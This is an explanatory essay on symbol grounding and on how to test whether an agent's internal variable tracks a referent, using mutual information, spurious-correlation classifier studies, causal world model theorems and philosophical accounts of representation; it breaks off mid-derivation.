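# How to tell whether an agent's internal variable tracks something in the world

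## What it means for an inner variable to track something in the world

An agent, whether a person or a machine, can contain a quantity that stands for something outside it. A thermostat responds to a current that rises and falls with the temperature of a room. A guard has a belief about whether anyone is in the building. Such a quantity is an *internal variable*, written X, and the thing it supposedly stands for is its *referent*, written x. The symbol grounding problem, an old question in philosophy and AI research, is how a symbol inside a system comes to be about anything outside it. A narrower question with more practical use is how an outsider could find out whether a given variable in a given agent stands for one particular thing.

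On an ordinary day, a meteorologist and a digital thermometer in the same room both get the temperature right. If sunlight falls on the thermometer, its casing absorbs radiation and the display rises well above the air temperature, with nothing in the device to correct it. If the power fails, the display flashes 99.99. A meteorologist who wants the right answer copes with both problems by moving the thermometer into the shade, mentally correcting for the sun, or estimating the temperature some other way. The contrast comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), who has written a series of essays on how to tell what another agent's symbols refer to.

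### Armstrong's definition

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (Armstrong, 2018) proposes that a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, across a set of environments E, if knowing X lets one predict x well within E. In that case, X *tracks* x in E. An environment here is one way the agent's surroundings can be, such as a laboratory bench, a sunny windowsill, or a room where someone has cut a wire.

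The definition has to include the set of environments E because people who argue about understanding often have different environments in mind. One person claims that X stands for x and gives a case in which it does. A sceptic gives a case in which X doesn't match x, and concludes that the agent never really understood x. The philosopher John Searle argued that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature. Armstrong takes the force of that argument to be empirical, because the thermostat's variable fails to match the temperature in too many environments. Once both sides name their environments, they may have little left to dispute. They can agree that the thermostat tracks temperature in a laboratory but not in houses where sunlight falls on the sensor.

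In those houses, "current" is a better label for X than "temperature", although the two labels were equally good in the laboratory. The thermostat responds to the current in the wire from its sensor, and if someone swaps the wire, it responds to the current in the new one. Over everyday environments, X therefore predicts the current much better than it predicts the temperature.

Armstrong later came to prefer the example of an empty greenhouse, where x is whether a person is inside. A door alarm rings when the opening door breaks a circuit. It misses a burglar who climbs through a window, and a gust of wind can set it off. A heat camera that detects anything of human size and warmth catches the burglar at the window, but a bear can trigger it, and an intruder can evade it by spraying the lens with paint that blocks infrared. A moderately attentive guard is harder to fool in either direction,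 though probably easier to alarm falsely than to slip past. The camera tracks x in more environments than the alarm does, and the guard in more than the camera, but a detector that works in more environments can still fail where another works. A burglar who paints the lens and then uses the door escapes the camera but sets off the alarm. One who dresses up as a table may get past the guard but still show up on the camera as a warm body.

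Armstrong extends this series to a superintelligent robot with no other task, and argues that even this robot would fail in some environments, because every computable procedure does, though some of those environments are absurdly contrived. If E included every possible environment, X would not track x for any agent anyone could build.

An agent can only be wrong about x if x has a definite value, so some apparent failures are not the agent's fault. Armstrong's example is the word "natural", which has no clear meaning outside a narrow range of cases. Other apparent failures are a matter of judgement. If a colleague whom the meteorologist knows and respects lies to her about the heating, and she "corrects" her estimate to a wrong value, one observer may see an ordinary mistake and another may see a gap in her understanding. The agent's position also matters. In Armstrong (2020), *Syntax, semantics,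 and symbol grounding, simplified*, an observer outside a room should trust an agent inside to count the people there, but generally should not trust that agent's count once the two have changed places. Armstrong arrives at the question "What are the symbols of A grounded as, and in what contexts?"

### Measuring how well X predicts x

"Predict well" needs a number, and Armstrong takes his from information theory. The *entropy* of x measures how uncertain one is about x before looking at anything else. If x takes its i-th value with probability pᵢ, then

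H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The *conditional entropy* H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows X. *Mutual information* is the difference between them,

I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

which is the number of bits that knowing X removes from the uncertainty about x.

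Suppose an intruder comes to the greenhouse on 50 of 100 nights. Before anyone checks the alarm, the uncertainty about whether an intruder came on a given night is 1 bit. The alarm rings on 48 of the 50 nights with an intruder and, by mistake, on 2 of the 50 without, so it is right on 96 nights. When it rings, the chance of an intruder is 0.96, and when it stays silent, the chance is 0.04. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04, or about 0.24 bits, so the alarm carries about 0.76 bits of information about whether an intruder came.

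Suppose instead that burglars come in through the window and the wind sometimes opens the door, so that the alarm rings on 25 of the nights with an intruder and 25 of the nights without. An intruder is then equally likely to be present or absent whether or not the alarm rings, so the mutual information is 0. The alarm is wired as before, and only E has changed. If we pool the two runs into one set of 200 nights, the alarm carries about 0.16 bits, and that figure would change with the share of windy nights. Anyone who reports a single score for a mixed set of environments should therefore also report the share of each environment.

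A plain count of correct nights would be a worse measure. If burglars came on only 2 nights in 100, an alarm with a dead battery would be right on the other 98 while carrying no information. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how the values are labelled. An alarm wired in reverse, so that it rings exactly when the greenhouse is empty, carries a full bit, and its owner only has to learn to read it the other way round. Predicting x from X therefore requires knowing which values of X go with which values of x, as well as a correlation between them. Armstrong gives the example of an encyclopaedia in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete. Its pages have the same entropy as when people could read them, but they are nearly useless until someone finds a short text with a translation alongside.

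### Cats, dogs and fur

It is harder to tell what a variable tracks when two candidates always occur together. Armstrong imagines a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, which learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output predicts both "cat" and "black" perfectly on those pictures, so "cat", "black" and "mix of blackness and catness" are equally good labels. Choosing between them requires a picture of a white cat or a black dog, however many pictures of the original sort are available.

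Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, built a real version by sorting a public collection of photographs by fur colour and training a classifier on 1,740 dark cats and 2,141 light dogs. It correctly classified 93.92% of new pictures with the same pairing, but only 45.78% of pictures of light cats and dark dogs, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on the opposite pairing fell from 92.75% to 48.45% when the colours were swapped, while one trained on all the pictures stayed around 90% on both pairings. If cats and dogs are equally common and misclassified equally often, the first classifier's output carries about 0.67 bits of information about the species with the familiar pairing and less than 0.01 with the colours swapped.

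"Mix of blackness and catness" is a fair description of what this classifier learned. In the swapped pictures every cat is light and every dog is dark, so a classifier that detected only colour would have got nearly all of them wrong, but this one got almost half of them right. Over both sorts of picture together, its output matched the fur colour about 74% of the time (calculated from the published scores) and the species about 69%.

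Penzel and Denzler also used an image-editing model to change the fur colour in single photographs in small steps. On average across ten photographs of cats, the two classifiers with lopsided training switched their answer, and the one with balanced training did not. No classifier changed its answer when the researchers instead darkened the background of a test picture. Penzel and Denzler infer that the lopsided classifiers ignore the animal and rely on fur colour. This conclusion covers only the pictures they edited, and the animal could still affect the classifiers' answers on others.

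A network trained on such data can also rely more on the animal than on its colour. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained a network on bright dogs and dark cats after it had already learned from a large general collection of photographs. It still classified 74.98% of the colour-swapped pictures correctly, and 66.45% when they reversed the pairing. They describe the problem with such data in terms of mutual information, because colour carries a great deal of information about the label in the training pictures and almost none in the test pictures. They credit the earlier training for their network's relatively good results, which is plausible, although the two studies used different networks and sorted the pictures differently. Evidently, one cannot tell what an agent's variable tracks just from the examples it learned from.

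### From tracking to understanding

To stay right about the temperature when her thermometer is in the sun, or when someone has put it in a fridge, the meteorologist has to know how sunlight and refrigerators affect thermometers. Armstrong is therefore generally willing to say that an agent understands x if its variable tracks x through enough interference.

This step could be too hasty, because many machine-learning systems cope with new surroundings although nobody has built causal knowledge into them, and they might be relying on other regularities. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, after observing some of a set of variables that influence one another. Someone alters the variables by local rules, such as fixing one at a value or shifting it by a constant, and tells the agent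 which alteration applies. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best possible policy. If the regret stays below a small bound δ under all such alterations and all random mixtures of them, then in almost all environments an outsider could use the agent's decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. For small δ, the bound on the error in those probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and for an agent with zero regret the error is zero.

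The proof uses the fact that, as the proportions in a mixture of alterations vary, the best decision at some point switches from one option to another. At that point the two options have equal expected payoffs, which gives an equation in the unknown probabilities, and enough such equations determine the model. Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment with its own cures and side effects. She cannot experiment on them, so to make good decisions from the start she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

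The 2024 theorem supports Armstrong's step but doesn't fully establish it. No real meteorologist is close to optimal under every alteration of every relevant variable, and Richens and Everitt expect that only part of the causal model could be recovered from a smaller range of alterations. They also assume that the agent's decision has no effect on its environment, but a meteorologist changes hers when she moves a thermometer into the shade. "Learned" in the theorem means only that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related result for agents that can achieve a wide range of simple goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

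The reverse does not follow. The next day, the same meteorologist is off duty, and when someone asks her how warm the room is, she gives a vague impression. Her X now predicts the temperature poorly and is easily disrupted, so by the original definition it does not track x, even though she knows as much meteorology as she did the day before.

Armstrong offers two ways to cover her case. One is to say that X would track the temperature if she wanted it to. The other is to look at what she knows about how temperature connects with the rest of the world, for instance that a thermometer reads too high in sunlight, even if she has no thermometer with her and does not care. He builds this into an extended definition, which requires the agent's whole model of the symbol to be reliable enough, across a wide variety of environments, to serve as evidence of how the referent behaves. The thermometer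 fails this definition too, because no motive or information would make it correct for sunlight.

The extension makes the claim harder to refute. Poor predictions within E count directly against the claim under the original definition, but under the extended one a defender can always reply that the agent was not trying. That reply is credible only if someone then gives the agent a reason to try, or asks it about thermometers in sunlight, and the errors disappear.

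### Getting at a hidden variable

The examples so far assume that someone can identify X and compare it with x. This is easy with a door alarm, because one can check the circuit, but it would be very difficult with the meteorologist, whose X is somewhere in her head. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* took the variables as given and put off the question of how to find them. One reader objected in the comments that this assumes the gap between symbol and meaning is already bridged. A person understands cups by using them long before having a word for them, the reader argued, and that early understanding may not be a variable at all. The objection matters if the definition is meant to explain where meaning comes from. The definition still works as a test, provided that investigators can identify some quantity in the agent and show that it predicts x.

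Armstrong gets around the difficulty for people by using their statements in place of the variable. If the meteorologist writes "21 degrees" in a notebook, the entry is a *report*, R, which can replace X as long as she has no incentive to lie and can put her estimate into words. For an AI, he adds, we may be able to see the symbols directly.

A *neural network* is a program made of many simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example after example, until the outputs are mostly right. The operations are arranged in *layers*. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, computes a new list from it and passes that to the next layer, and so on up to the output. The list that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input is an *activation*.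 After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so the activations are the natural place to look for an internal variable.

A basic *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. It writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Because it learns from text, one of its variables might track how people write about snow and cold rather than the weather itself. Armstrong raised this possibility about GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

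An investigator can thus learn about a hidden X from what the agent says or writes (report), from what it does when circumstances change (behaviour) or, in an artificial system, from its activations (internal reading). All three kinds of evidence are indirect. A report depends on the agent's honesty and on its ability to describe its own state. Behaviour depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it represents. For example, a guard who stays in his chair may have seen nobody, or may have seen someone and not care. Activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so they are hard to interpret in much the same way as the encyclopaedia in Linear A.

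As *General agents contain world models* points out, everything a network does is a function of its activations, so if a sufficiently general agent must have a model of its world, the activations must encode that model. This is a theoretical reason to expect that a search of the activations will find something, but the theorem doesn't establish where in the network to look for the temperature of the room, or whether the temperature has its own variable there.

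## What must be added to correlation

Armstrong's definition takes a variable X and a referent x as given and measures how well one predicts the other. An investigator who is free to choose either of them can nearly always find an excellent match, so a high score means little until we know how she chose the pair.

### A waterfall that matches the guard

Let X be the greenhouse guard's belief each midnight about whether an intruder is inside. Suppose a nearby waterfall is never in exactly the same state twice. An investigator could record its state at midnight for 100 nights and list the states from the nights when the guard believed there was an intruder. Let x be 1 when the waterfall is in a listed state and 0 otherwise. X predicts x perfectly over those 100 nights, so under the bare definition the guard's belief is a symbol for something about the waterfall.

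Arguments of this sort began as attacks on the idea that a physical object computes one thing rather than another. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, under a suitable mapping, any ordinary object runs every program with a finite number of states. Searle held that in the same sense the wall behind him was running a word processor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the claim that a waterfall plays chess, and objected that whoever translates its states into moves has to do all the computation needed to play.

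The greenhouse example has the same fault. If the guard believed in an intruder on 50 of the 100 nights, specifying which 50 takes about 96 bits. The list must contain that information, so anyone who writes it has in effect copied out X. On the 101st night the waterfall is in a state that is not on the list, so x is 0 whatever the guard believes, and the match no longer holds.

Armstrong proposes penalising complicated definitions of x, and defining x only by concepts that make sense without reference to X. The second requirement is needed because even a short definition can guarantee the correlation. If an intruder is defined as "whatever makes the guard believe in an intruder", the guard is never wrong, because a mannequin that alarms him counts as an intruder and a burglar who fools him by dressing as a table does not.

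An agent's internal variable can still help us choose between definitions of what it tracks, as long as each definition makes sense without reference to the agent. For example, "there is a swan" and "there is a white swan" both meet this condition. To find out whether someone thinks of black swans as swans, we can compare her estimate of whether a swan is around with each of these statements.

### A better X than the agent has

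The opposite trick starts from a fixed x, such as the temperature of a room, and looks for an X inside a person. Armstrong imagines a superintelligence that uses everything she senses to work out the temperature far better than she can from her vague feeling that it's rather warm. Its estimate is a function of her internal state, so in a technical sense it is a variable inside her, and it tracks the temperature better than anything she actually relies on. Armstrong thinks this would probably hold even if the superintelligence could read only her short-term memory.

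According to information theory, processing a signal can preserve or destroy the information in it but can't add any. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of the eye. The retina's output already contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to make the object's identity easy to read off. Measured by mutual information alone, those later stages would never score higher than the retina.

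Armstrong would therefore choose the internal variable X by how the agent uses it. In a program, one can look at the named variables. In a person, one can ask which parts of the brain respond to the question "Are you feeling hot?" and which correspond to the answer "yes". An X that correlates better with temperature is legitimate if it is natural for the person. For example, someone who has practised estimating temperatures acquires a more accurate internal estimate, and one can check this by having her write her estimates down.

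This criterion leaves some cases open. An untrained person asked to estimate the temperature may allow for her fever or for having just come in from the cold, and it is unclear whether her estimate existed before the question or she formed it in order to answer. Another person may have a good gut instinct about whom to trust but rarely consult it. That instinct could count as a variable that tracks trustworthiness well, or only as one input to a conscious judgement that tracks it badly.

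Correlation is thus a good test of a pair that someone has chosen on other grounds. Armstrong warns that it stops being a good test when an investigator tries to maximize it by adjusting X to fit x or x to fit X. The warning applies to *probes*, small separate models that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe might correctly predict which squares are black, white or empty because it has learned the rules of the game and computes the position from the list of moves, which the activations preserve. In that case, the model might not represent the position at all.

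### Rabbits and flies

Even with a well-chosen X, several sensible referents may fit equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". A picture of a white cat could separate the candidates for the classifier that had seen only black cats and white dogs, but no environment can separate these two meanings, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one.

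Armstrong treats the two translations as the same for the purpose of prediction. An observer may even use a variable that the agent lacks. If someone feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold, an observer can treat "fear plus disgust" as her symbol for cold and predict the temperature from it, although she has no concept of that combination. Observation can't distinguish the two translations, but a speaker who can talk about detached and undetached parts can say which she means.

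Ordinary ambiguities are easier to resolve, and the relations among an agent's own variables help. Suppose that "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that the agent has another symbol, "snark", which probably means "fur". If the agent nearly always expects snark where there is gavagai, "rabbit" is the more likely translation. If it almost never does, "cooked meal" is more likely. But an agent that has seen only white rabbits may have a symbol for white rabbits, or a symbol for rabbits and a belief that all rabbits are white. Its behavior would be much the same in either case, at least until it saw a brown rabbit.

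The problem arises even in animals without language, such as frogs. A frog's optic tectum, a region of its brain, responds to small dark moving spots, and this activity leads the frog to snap at them. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have known this for decades and still dispute whether the activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object". They also mention studies that purport to show that frogs hunt cardboard cutouts that look and move roughly like worms just as they hunt real worms. If E includes cardboard, X predicts "small moving object" better than it predicts "food".

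That seems to settle the matter in favour of the small moving object. But if X stands for a small moving object, a frog that catches a piece of cardboard has made no mistake, whereas if X stands for food, it has. Whether an error occurred depends on what X stands for, so we can't use errors to decide what X stands for without an independent standard of what counts as an error.

### Information without accuracy

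Mutual information also misses some consistent errors. Suppose a woman is reaching for a cup that is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, four to the left of her nose and four to the right. Her visual signal X takes a different value for each position, so it carries 3 bits about where the cup is. She then puts on prism glasses that swap left and right, so each position produces the signal that its mirror image used to produce. X still carries 3 bits, because anyone who knows about the glasses can work out the exact position from it. But until she adapts, she reaches to the wrong side every time.

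The owner of an alarm wired in reverse can learn to read it correctly, but the woman's arm still responds to the signals by the old rule. Baker and colleagues call cases like hers *misuse*. The information about the cup is present and in a usable form, but the system that controls her reach uses it to produce the wrong movement.

Information alone also doesn't determine whether a response is an error. When the wind opens a greenhouse door and sets off the alarm, the owner calls it a false alarm. But if only information matters, the ring could equally mean "a person or the wind has opened the door", which would make it correct. Baker and colleagues make the same point about seeing a face in an electrical outlet. A brain area that responds to both faces and outlets could be correctly representing "face or outlet". To call its response to an outlet a *misrepresentation*, in which a variable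 stands for x but has the wrong value, one needs a reason to say that the area's function is to represent faces.

### Function and history

One such reason is the variable's past. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose theory Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, held that a state carries the information that P only if P has probability 1 given the state and certain background conditions. A state that carries information can't be wrong, so Dretske distinguished representing from carrying information. On his account, a mental state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the subject's learning period. Suppose a child learns to recognise dogs in good light, until a certain state occurs in her only when a dog is present. If a fox later sets off that state at dusk, the state still represents a dog, so it is wrong. The weakness of this account is that the end of the learning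 period is hard to date. If the child is still learning when she sees the fox, the state may have come to mean "dog or fox".

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that what a state represents depends on natural selection, specifically on what had to be true in the past for the behaviour it produced to benefit the organism. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the small dark thing was edible, so the state represents food, and a frog that snaps at cardboard is in error. A critic can reply that evolution selected the ability to detect small dark moving things, which happened to be food in the ancestral pond. Selection history therefore provides a standard for error, but doesn't always determine which standard is correct.

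The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and incorrect representation explains why it fails. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the same representation can support either success or failure. A traveller who lines up a map of Toronto with his compass will reliably reach his destination. If he lines it up the wrong way round and follows only half of its turns, he will reliably get lost, yet he has the same map in both cases. A defender of functions could reply that the map gets its content from the people who made it and used it properly, and that one traveller's misuse doesn't change that. The objection is stronger against anyone who would determine a representation's content from a single agent's present successes.

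A company designed and sold the door alarm to detect intruders, so a ring caused by the wind is an error. This function comes from the designer, not from anything the alarm does for itself, and an alarm with a dead battery has it too. A function can determine what x is and what would count as a mistake, but someone still has to measure how often X matches x.

### Information that the system uses

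Other proposals rely less on the past and more on what the variable does in the system now. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, summarise three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a language model represents a property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural:

- *Information*: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
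- *Use*: the model uses the pattern in the right way to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, in principle, get the property wrong.

The use condition is easy to check for a plural noun. After "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If someone edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular and "is" becomes more likely than "are", the model was using that representation for grammatical number.

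The alarm meets all three of Harding's conditions on calm nights. Its circuit carries information about intruders. The bell depends on the circuit, since cutting the wire makes it ring with the door shut. The alarm can also make errors, because it can ring when nobody is there, which is wrong if its task is to detect people. If its task is to detect an open door, it meets the conditions for "open door" instead, and ringing when the wind opens the door is correct. Harding's conditions therefore exclude variables that are merely correlated, but they can determine a variable's content only if the system's task is known.

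Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, though perhaps not all necessary. The state must carry information about a feature of the world, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable robust behaviour towards the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but a traveller doesn't use the map to do anything with ink, so for him it represents only the streets. The requirement of robust behaviour also favours a narrower description of the alarm. In a greenhouse with windows, the circuit represents the door, because the bell rings whenever the door opens, whoever or whatever opens it, but not when a burglar climbs through a window.

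Baker and colleagues sort existing definitions of representation into three levels rather than choosing one. At the first level, any state that carries information about something represents it, provided the link isn't a coincidence. Under this definition, the alarm's circuit represents an open door, an intruder and a gust of wind at the same time.

At their second level, the information must be useful for the system's goals or in a form that the system could use. Researchers often test whether the form is usable with a *linear decoder*, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If this simple calculation can recover x, the next stage of the brain or network probably could too. Whether information is usable depends on the reader, just as an encrypted file is usable only by someone with the key. Whether it is useful depends on the task. The texture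 of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for the way through, but it matters to one that wants to climb out. The alarm's single on-or-off signal is in a form that the bell can use, and it is useful if the goal is to catch burglars.

At the third level, the system must actually use the state. Researchers have influenced monkeys' judgements of which way a field of dots was moving by changing the activity of brain area MT. Many other parts of the nervous system may carry information about the dots, but they would not represent the motion at this level if changing them had no effect on the judgement. The alarm meets this requirement because cutting the wire makes the bell ring, but this test does not show whether the circuit represents the door or the intruder.

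The effect on behaviour must also fit the supposed content. A stroke might change how a frog hunts without having anything to do with what its neurons represent. Stimulating the right neurons, so that the frog snaps at a worm that isn't there, would produce an effect that does fit. The third level also leaves out states that matter only later. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't use that memory to act on the phrase's meaning until she learns the language.

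Baker and colleagues insist that the higher levels suit different questions and are not better. But without evidence that the agent uses a variable, it is hard to tell whether the variable belongs to the agent or to the investigator's decoder. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they also asked visitors to their poster which notion of representation they had in mind and which one they used in their publications. Some used a lower-level notion in their publications than the one they had in mind, and none used a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it is a reason to check whether an author who writes that a network "represents" something has shown more than correlation.

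### Belief asks for more

Unlike an alarm's signal, a belief that Paris is in France has logical relations to other beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something inside a language model belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the representation be mostly right on questions where we know the answers and expect the model to have true beliefs. Interpreters of an unknown language likewise start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leave monetary policy for later. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain why a model performs well. However, on settled facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by the scientific community",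 so a representation of either would also pass the test.

*Coherence* requires that beliefs fit together. A model that is confident the cup is to the right of the dog should be equally confident that the dog is to the left of the cup, and should doubt that the cup is not to the right of the dog. The representation must also extend to combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". One can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough, because "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent property of sentences.

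*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for our benefit, because without it nobody could train the method on questions with known answers and then apply it to open ones. They accept that a model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects and still, in some sense, have beliefs, so a lack of uniformity doesn't show that a particular variable fails to track its own x.

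*Use* requires that the representation affect the output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model is advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. An experimenter shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This condition is generally harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the agent's aims. For example, true beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, but they will say different things.

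The alarm is accurate on calm nights and its circuit affects the bell, but it cannot combine "someone is here" with anything else or negate it, and it deals with only one subject. So we can say that it represents an open door but doesn't believe anything, without assuming that machines must lack some mysterious ingredient.

### Temperature, or what people write about it?

Suppose a language model has a variable that rises when the text it is reading describes hot weather. Armstrong draws a causal graph from the weather to such a text. The weather affects a meteorologist's mental model, which shapes a television forecast. The forecast shapes a viewer's idea of the weather, and the viewer writes it in a diary. One can compare any two points along this path. The viewer's idea may match the meteorologist's perfectly while both are wrong about the weather. The sentence "There is an approximate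 yearly cycle in the weather" is true at both ends of the graph, but at one end it is about days and rainfall, and at the other about diary entries and how often they contain words such as "snow" and "umbrella".

A model that continues the diary could extrapolate from the words alone, or it could infer today's weather from the text, predict tomorrow's and work out what the diarist would write about it. To tell these methods apart, Armstrong suggests ending the last entry with a promise to leave for two days, without the diary, if tomorrow is sunny. A model that works through the weather and predicts sun should predict an empty entry. A model that only extends the pattern of words would have no basis for predicting one. Armstrong notes that the test could fail if earlier parts of the diary contain similar promises followed by gaps, because the words alone would then be enough to predict the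 gap. As long as this easier method works, training puts little pressure on the model to learn to work through the weather.

As with cats and fur colour, we need texts in which the two candidates differ. For example, a diarist might complain of freezing all through July while mentioning that the tar on the road has melted. If the model's variable follows the complaints, it tracks a way of writing. If it follows the heat implied by the melted tar, "temperature" is the better label, at least for texts like these.

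Some philosophers think no such test would be enough. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, compared a symbolic AI program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown words and never to the things they refer to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that a similar problem arises for language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but they think some models can solve it. They point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. They argue that models trained this way have the kind of causal and historical relation to the world that gives internal states a meaning of their own, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary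 nor sufficient for this.

If content depends on function, rewarding a model's answers could plausibly give its internal states content about the world. When people reward an answer because it is right about Toronto, the states that produced it survive partly because of how things are in Toronto. However, people can only reward what seems right to them. Goldstein and Levinstein note that there is no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, only to produce plausible or pleasing text. That would favour states that track what the raters believe. Against this, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the goal of a training process doesn't settle how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them leave descendants.

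In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière that they have missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. Most words can be learned from other words, but some must be grounded directly, in the ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to. He estimates that learning the rest of a dictionary requires at least around 1,000 directly grounded words. Blind people learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them, because their own experience has grounded enough of the words that others use. A language model on its own has no such starting set, so its words are grounded only for the people who read them. He thinks a robot that could learn to recognise and handle apples would have a chance of grounding its words directly.

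The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harnad asks when a word means something *to* the system that produces it. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim that language models understand anything, and defend only the connection between internal states and the world. Whether a variable tracks the temperature across a given set of texts is a narrower question than either, and can be answered without settling their dispute. Harnad's objection still limits how widely the answer applies, because a model that receives only text can have no more information about today's weather than the text provides.

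### What each kind of evidence can test

In the table, decoding means predicting x from the agent's internal activity, and intervention means changing that activity to see what happens. None of the four kinds of evidence shows a variable's history, which has to be learned from records of the agent's evolution, training or design.

| Condition | Reports | Behaviour | Decoding | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
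| X carries information about x | Yes, if the report matches X | Only if the agent acts on X | Yes | No |
| The agent could use the information | Yes, if it can put X into words | Yes, if it acts on X | Only given an assumption about what the agent can read | Yes, if the change has a fitting effect |
| The agent does use it | Only for making the report | Yes, by inference from changed circumstances | No | Yes |
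| X stands for x and not a rival | If the agent can describe the difference | If the test separates the two | If the test separates the two | Partly, if the effect fits only one |
| X can be wrong | Yes, but a lie can look like an error | Yes, given the agent's goal | Yes, but the decoder may be at fault | Yes, by setting a wrong value and looking for the matching mistake |
| Beliefs cohere | Yes | Sometimes, through choices | Yes | Yes, if a change to one belief carries over to others |
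| One format serves all subjects | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| X has the right function or history | No | No | No | No |

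## Human reports as stand-ins for an inner variable

When a meteorologist's notebook entry stands in for the estimate in her head, it can go wrong in two places. She may have the temperature wrong, or she may write down something other than what she thinks. As a diagram, this is

x → X → R

where x is the temperature, X is her estimate and R is the entry. The diagram contains an assumption, which is that the temperature affects the entry only through her estimate. Anyone who already knew X could not predict R any better by also learning x.

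### What an accurate report guarantees

Under that assumption, an accurate report is excellent evidence about the hidden estimate. The proof is short. We can add up the information that X and R together provide about x in two orders:

I(x; X, R) = I(x; X) + I(x; R | X)

I(x; X, R) = I(x; R) + I(x; X | R)

A term with a vertical bar is the information that one variable adds for someone who already knows the other. In the chain, R adds nothing for someone who knows X, so I(x; R | X) is zero, and therefore

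I(x; X) = I(x; R) + I(x; X | R)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(x; X) is at least as large as I(x; R). This is the *data-processing inequality*. If the notebook carries 0.76 bits about whether the room is above 20 degrees, her estimates carry at least 0.76 bits too.

We can conclude much less from a poor report, because the inequality holds even if X is perfect and R is worthless. Her estimates may be bad, but she may also be lying, or she may think in Fahrenheit and convert badly.

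An accurate report R proves that an inner variable X tracks the world x only if all the information R carries about x passes through X. Suppose a woman gives no thought to a room's temperature until somebody asks, and then glances at a thermometer on the wall. Her answer is right, but the information came from the glance and bypassed whatever she had in mind a minute earlier. For that earlier X, I(x; R | X) is not zero and the proof fails. Her answer does show that she had a good estimate when she spoke. That may be all we need, but an estimate she formed then can't explain why she took off her coat ten minutes before.

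The question can also prompt an answer that doesn't depend on the inner variable. A lawyer who asks a witness "It was freezing in there, wasn't it?" has supplied the answer. Neutral wording helps, and so does asking the witness after she has left the room, although she may still work out the temperature by remembering what people were wearing.

### Dividing the blame

How far can we get if the chain does hold? Take a yes/no question, such as whether an intruder is in the greenhouse, with even odds. Let the guard's belief be right with probability a, and let his report match his belief with probability b, whether or not the belief is right. His report is correct if both links work or if both fail, so

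P(report correct) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

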